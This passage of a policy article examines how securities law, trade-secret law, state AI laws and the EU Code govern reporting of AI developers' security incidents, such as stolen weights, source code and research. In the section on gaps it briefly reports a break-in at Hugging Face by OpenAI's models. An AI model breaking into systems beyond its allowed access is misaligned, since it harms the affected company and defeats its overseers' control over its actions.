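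**Google's chip secrets.** Alphabet is listed, and an employee who copies confidential files to a personal account against company rules has probably caused a cyber incident under the SEC's definition. Whether the incident was material is harder to judge. The theft turned out to do little damage, since Ding built nothing with the documents, but when Google found the uploads it knew only that an engineer who had pitched a start-up in Beijing had copied the designs. The state laws would matter only if the files Ding uploaded in December 2023, some of which had information about employees, included something like Social Security numbers.

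### What falls outside every rule

The biggest gap is for research ideas. A private developer can lose years of unpublished methods without having to tell a regulator. It can also lose source code without reporting it, so Mistral had no duty under any of these rules to report the repositories that hackers offered for sale in May 2026, unless they contained personal data. xAI was free to settle privately with the engineer it accused of taking its files.

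The AI laws apply to developers of very large models, so they don't cover suppliers and victims either. Mercor, the recruiting company whose stolen data reportedly helped outsiders find Mythos, had to warn Anthropic about a leaked naming pattern only if their contract required it. Hugging Face doesn't train models of that size either, so its notice about the break-in by OpenAI's models was largely voluntary, which makes its speed more impressive.

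A law on reporting stolen ideas would be harder to write than one on stolen weights. Weights are a file, and a developer can usually tell whether someone copied it, but ideas also leave with people who change jobs. If developers had to report every suspected loss of an idea, they would file a large number of reports about departing staff, many of them unfair. A duty to report break-ins to systems that hold unpublished research would avoid most of that problem, and it would have covered the break-in to the OpenAI forum.

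### Trade secrets and the stock market

Trade-secret law gives companies a reason to say little about a theft. Describing what the thief took might end a secret's legal protection, although announcing the theft does not by itself do so. Admitting poor security also helps a defendant argue that the company did not take the reasonable steps the law requires. A company's lawyers will therefore tend to advise a short statement or none.

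Under the new laws, developers in California and New York can black out trade secrets in the safety documents they must publish. They have to describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the full version for five years. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421* has the New York wording.

A stock-market listing gives lawyers a reason to advise disclosure. Investors can sue over a misleading statement, and silence about a known loss can make other statements misleading. In 2018 Google found a flaw that had exposed private data from its social network, Google+, and decided not to announce it. When the press reported the flaw, shareholders sued its parent company, Alphabet, which had told them in its quarterly reports that its risks had not materially changed. A federal appeals court let the claim go ahead in 2021, and Alphabet settled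 in 2024 for $350 million.

Listing also makes it harder for a company to claim a large loss in court and then tell investors that the loss was immaterial. xAI told a judge that the files its engineer took could save a competitor billions of dollars, a claim that would be hard for a listed company to reconcile with calling the loss immaterial. Prosecutors' claims about the value of Google's designs create a similar problem for Alphabet, although it can reply that designs worth a lot to a start-up may still be immaterial to a business of its size.

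Anthropic may soon have to make these judgements. It announced that it had sent the SEC a confidential draft of the registration document it needs to sell shares to the public, and Fortune gives 26 October 2026 as the date of the public filing. The four-day rule does not apply until the registration takes effect, but the document must not omit material facts. A warning that hackers might steal the company's weights would be misleading if the company knew they had already been stolen. Once listed, the company would have to consider a filing for leaks like those of spring 2026, when news of its unreleased model seems to have moved other companies' share prices.

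Securities disclosure rules are a limited substitute for a reporting law because they protect investors, not the public. The theft of a dangerous but unprofitable model might be immaterial to investors in a very large company, and a small private developer might have no public shareholders to tell. The trade associations' proposal would weaken the disclosure rule, though the general ban on misleading investors would remain.

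### The argument over confidential reports

The argument for keeping reports confidential is strong. A useful report describes how the thief got in, which warnings the company missed and which weaknesses it has not yet repaired. If attackers, rivals and shareholders' lawyers could read it, the company would write as little as possible. Penalties can make a company file a report but can't easily make it candid. California's form requires only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, whether it involved internal use of a model, and a "short and plain statement" of what happened. Any further detail is voluntary. To encourage candor, the EU Code does not treat reporting as an admission of wrongdoing, although act legal doubts whether this will hold in practice.

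Aviation is the usual example of the benefits of confidential reporting. Pilots and air traffic controllers report mistakes in confidence to a system run by NASA, the US space agency, and the system receives around 100,000 reports a year. Few of them would report if their employers could read what they wrote. The comparison is imperfect because pilots report voluntarily, in return for some protection from penalties, while the AI laws require companies to report.

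The aviation system also supports publishing reports, because NASA removes the names and publishes many of them. A pilot at another airline can read about a mistake without learning who made it. California and New York will publish anonymous, "aggregated" information, which could be little more than a count. The EU Code treats reports as confidential and does not provide for a public summary.

This secrecy harms other developers most. OpenAI's public admission about Hugging Face led Anthropic to check its own tests, and a confidential report to California would not have done so unless an official had passed on the warning. Under the law, the reports go only to government bodies, and there is no procedure for alerting other developers.

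Outsiders also can't check whether the system works, because they can't see whether a company reported an incident, whether it described the incident accurately, or whether the agency did anything about it. A developer can reassure the public by saying it has informed the authorities, but the public can't check how much it told them. The agencies' files are a risk too, since a collection of reports about weaknesses at the leading AI companies would be a valuable target for a foreign intelligence service.

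Much of the conflict eases once the company has repaired the weakness. The EU Code already requires a final report, with an analysis of the cause, within 60 days of the incident's resolution. A public version without trade secrets would give other developers most of what they need and attackers little. It would still embarrass the company, which might then be less frank in the confidential version, but Hugging Face and Anthropic have published detailed accounts of their failures without obvious commercial harm.

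No agency seems to have published a summary of the reports it has received. California's first is due after 1 January 2027, and New York's a year later. It will be difficult to keep companies anonymous, because the drafters of the EU Code assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to follow its rules on systemic risk, and readers who follow the news could guess who was involved. A summary with no incidents could mean that nothing had gone wrong, that companies had failed to notice or report something, or that thieves had taken weights but nobody had yet been hurt.
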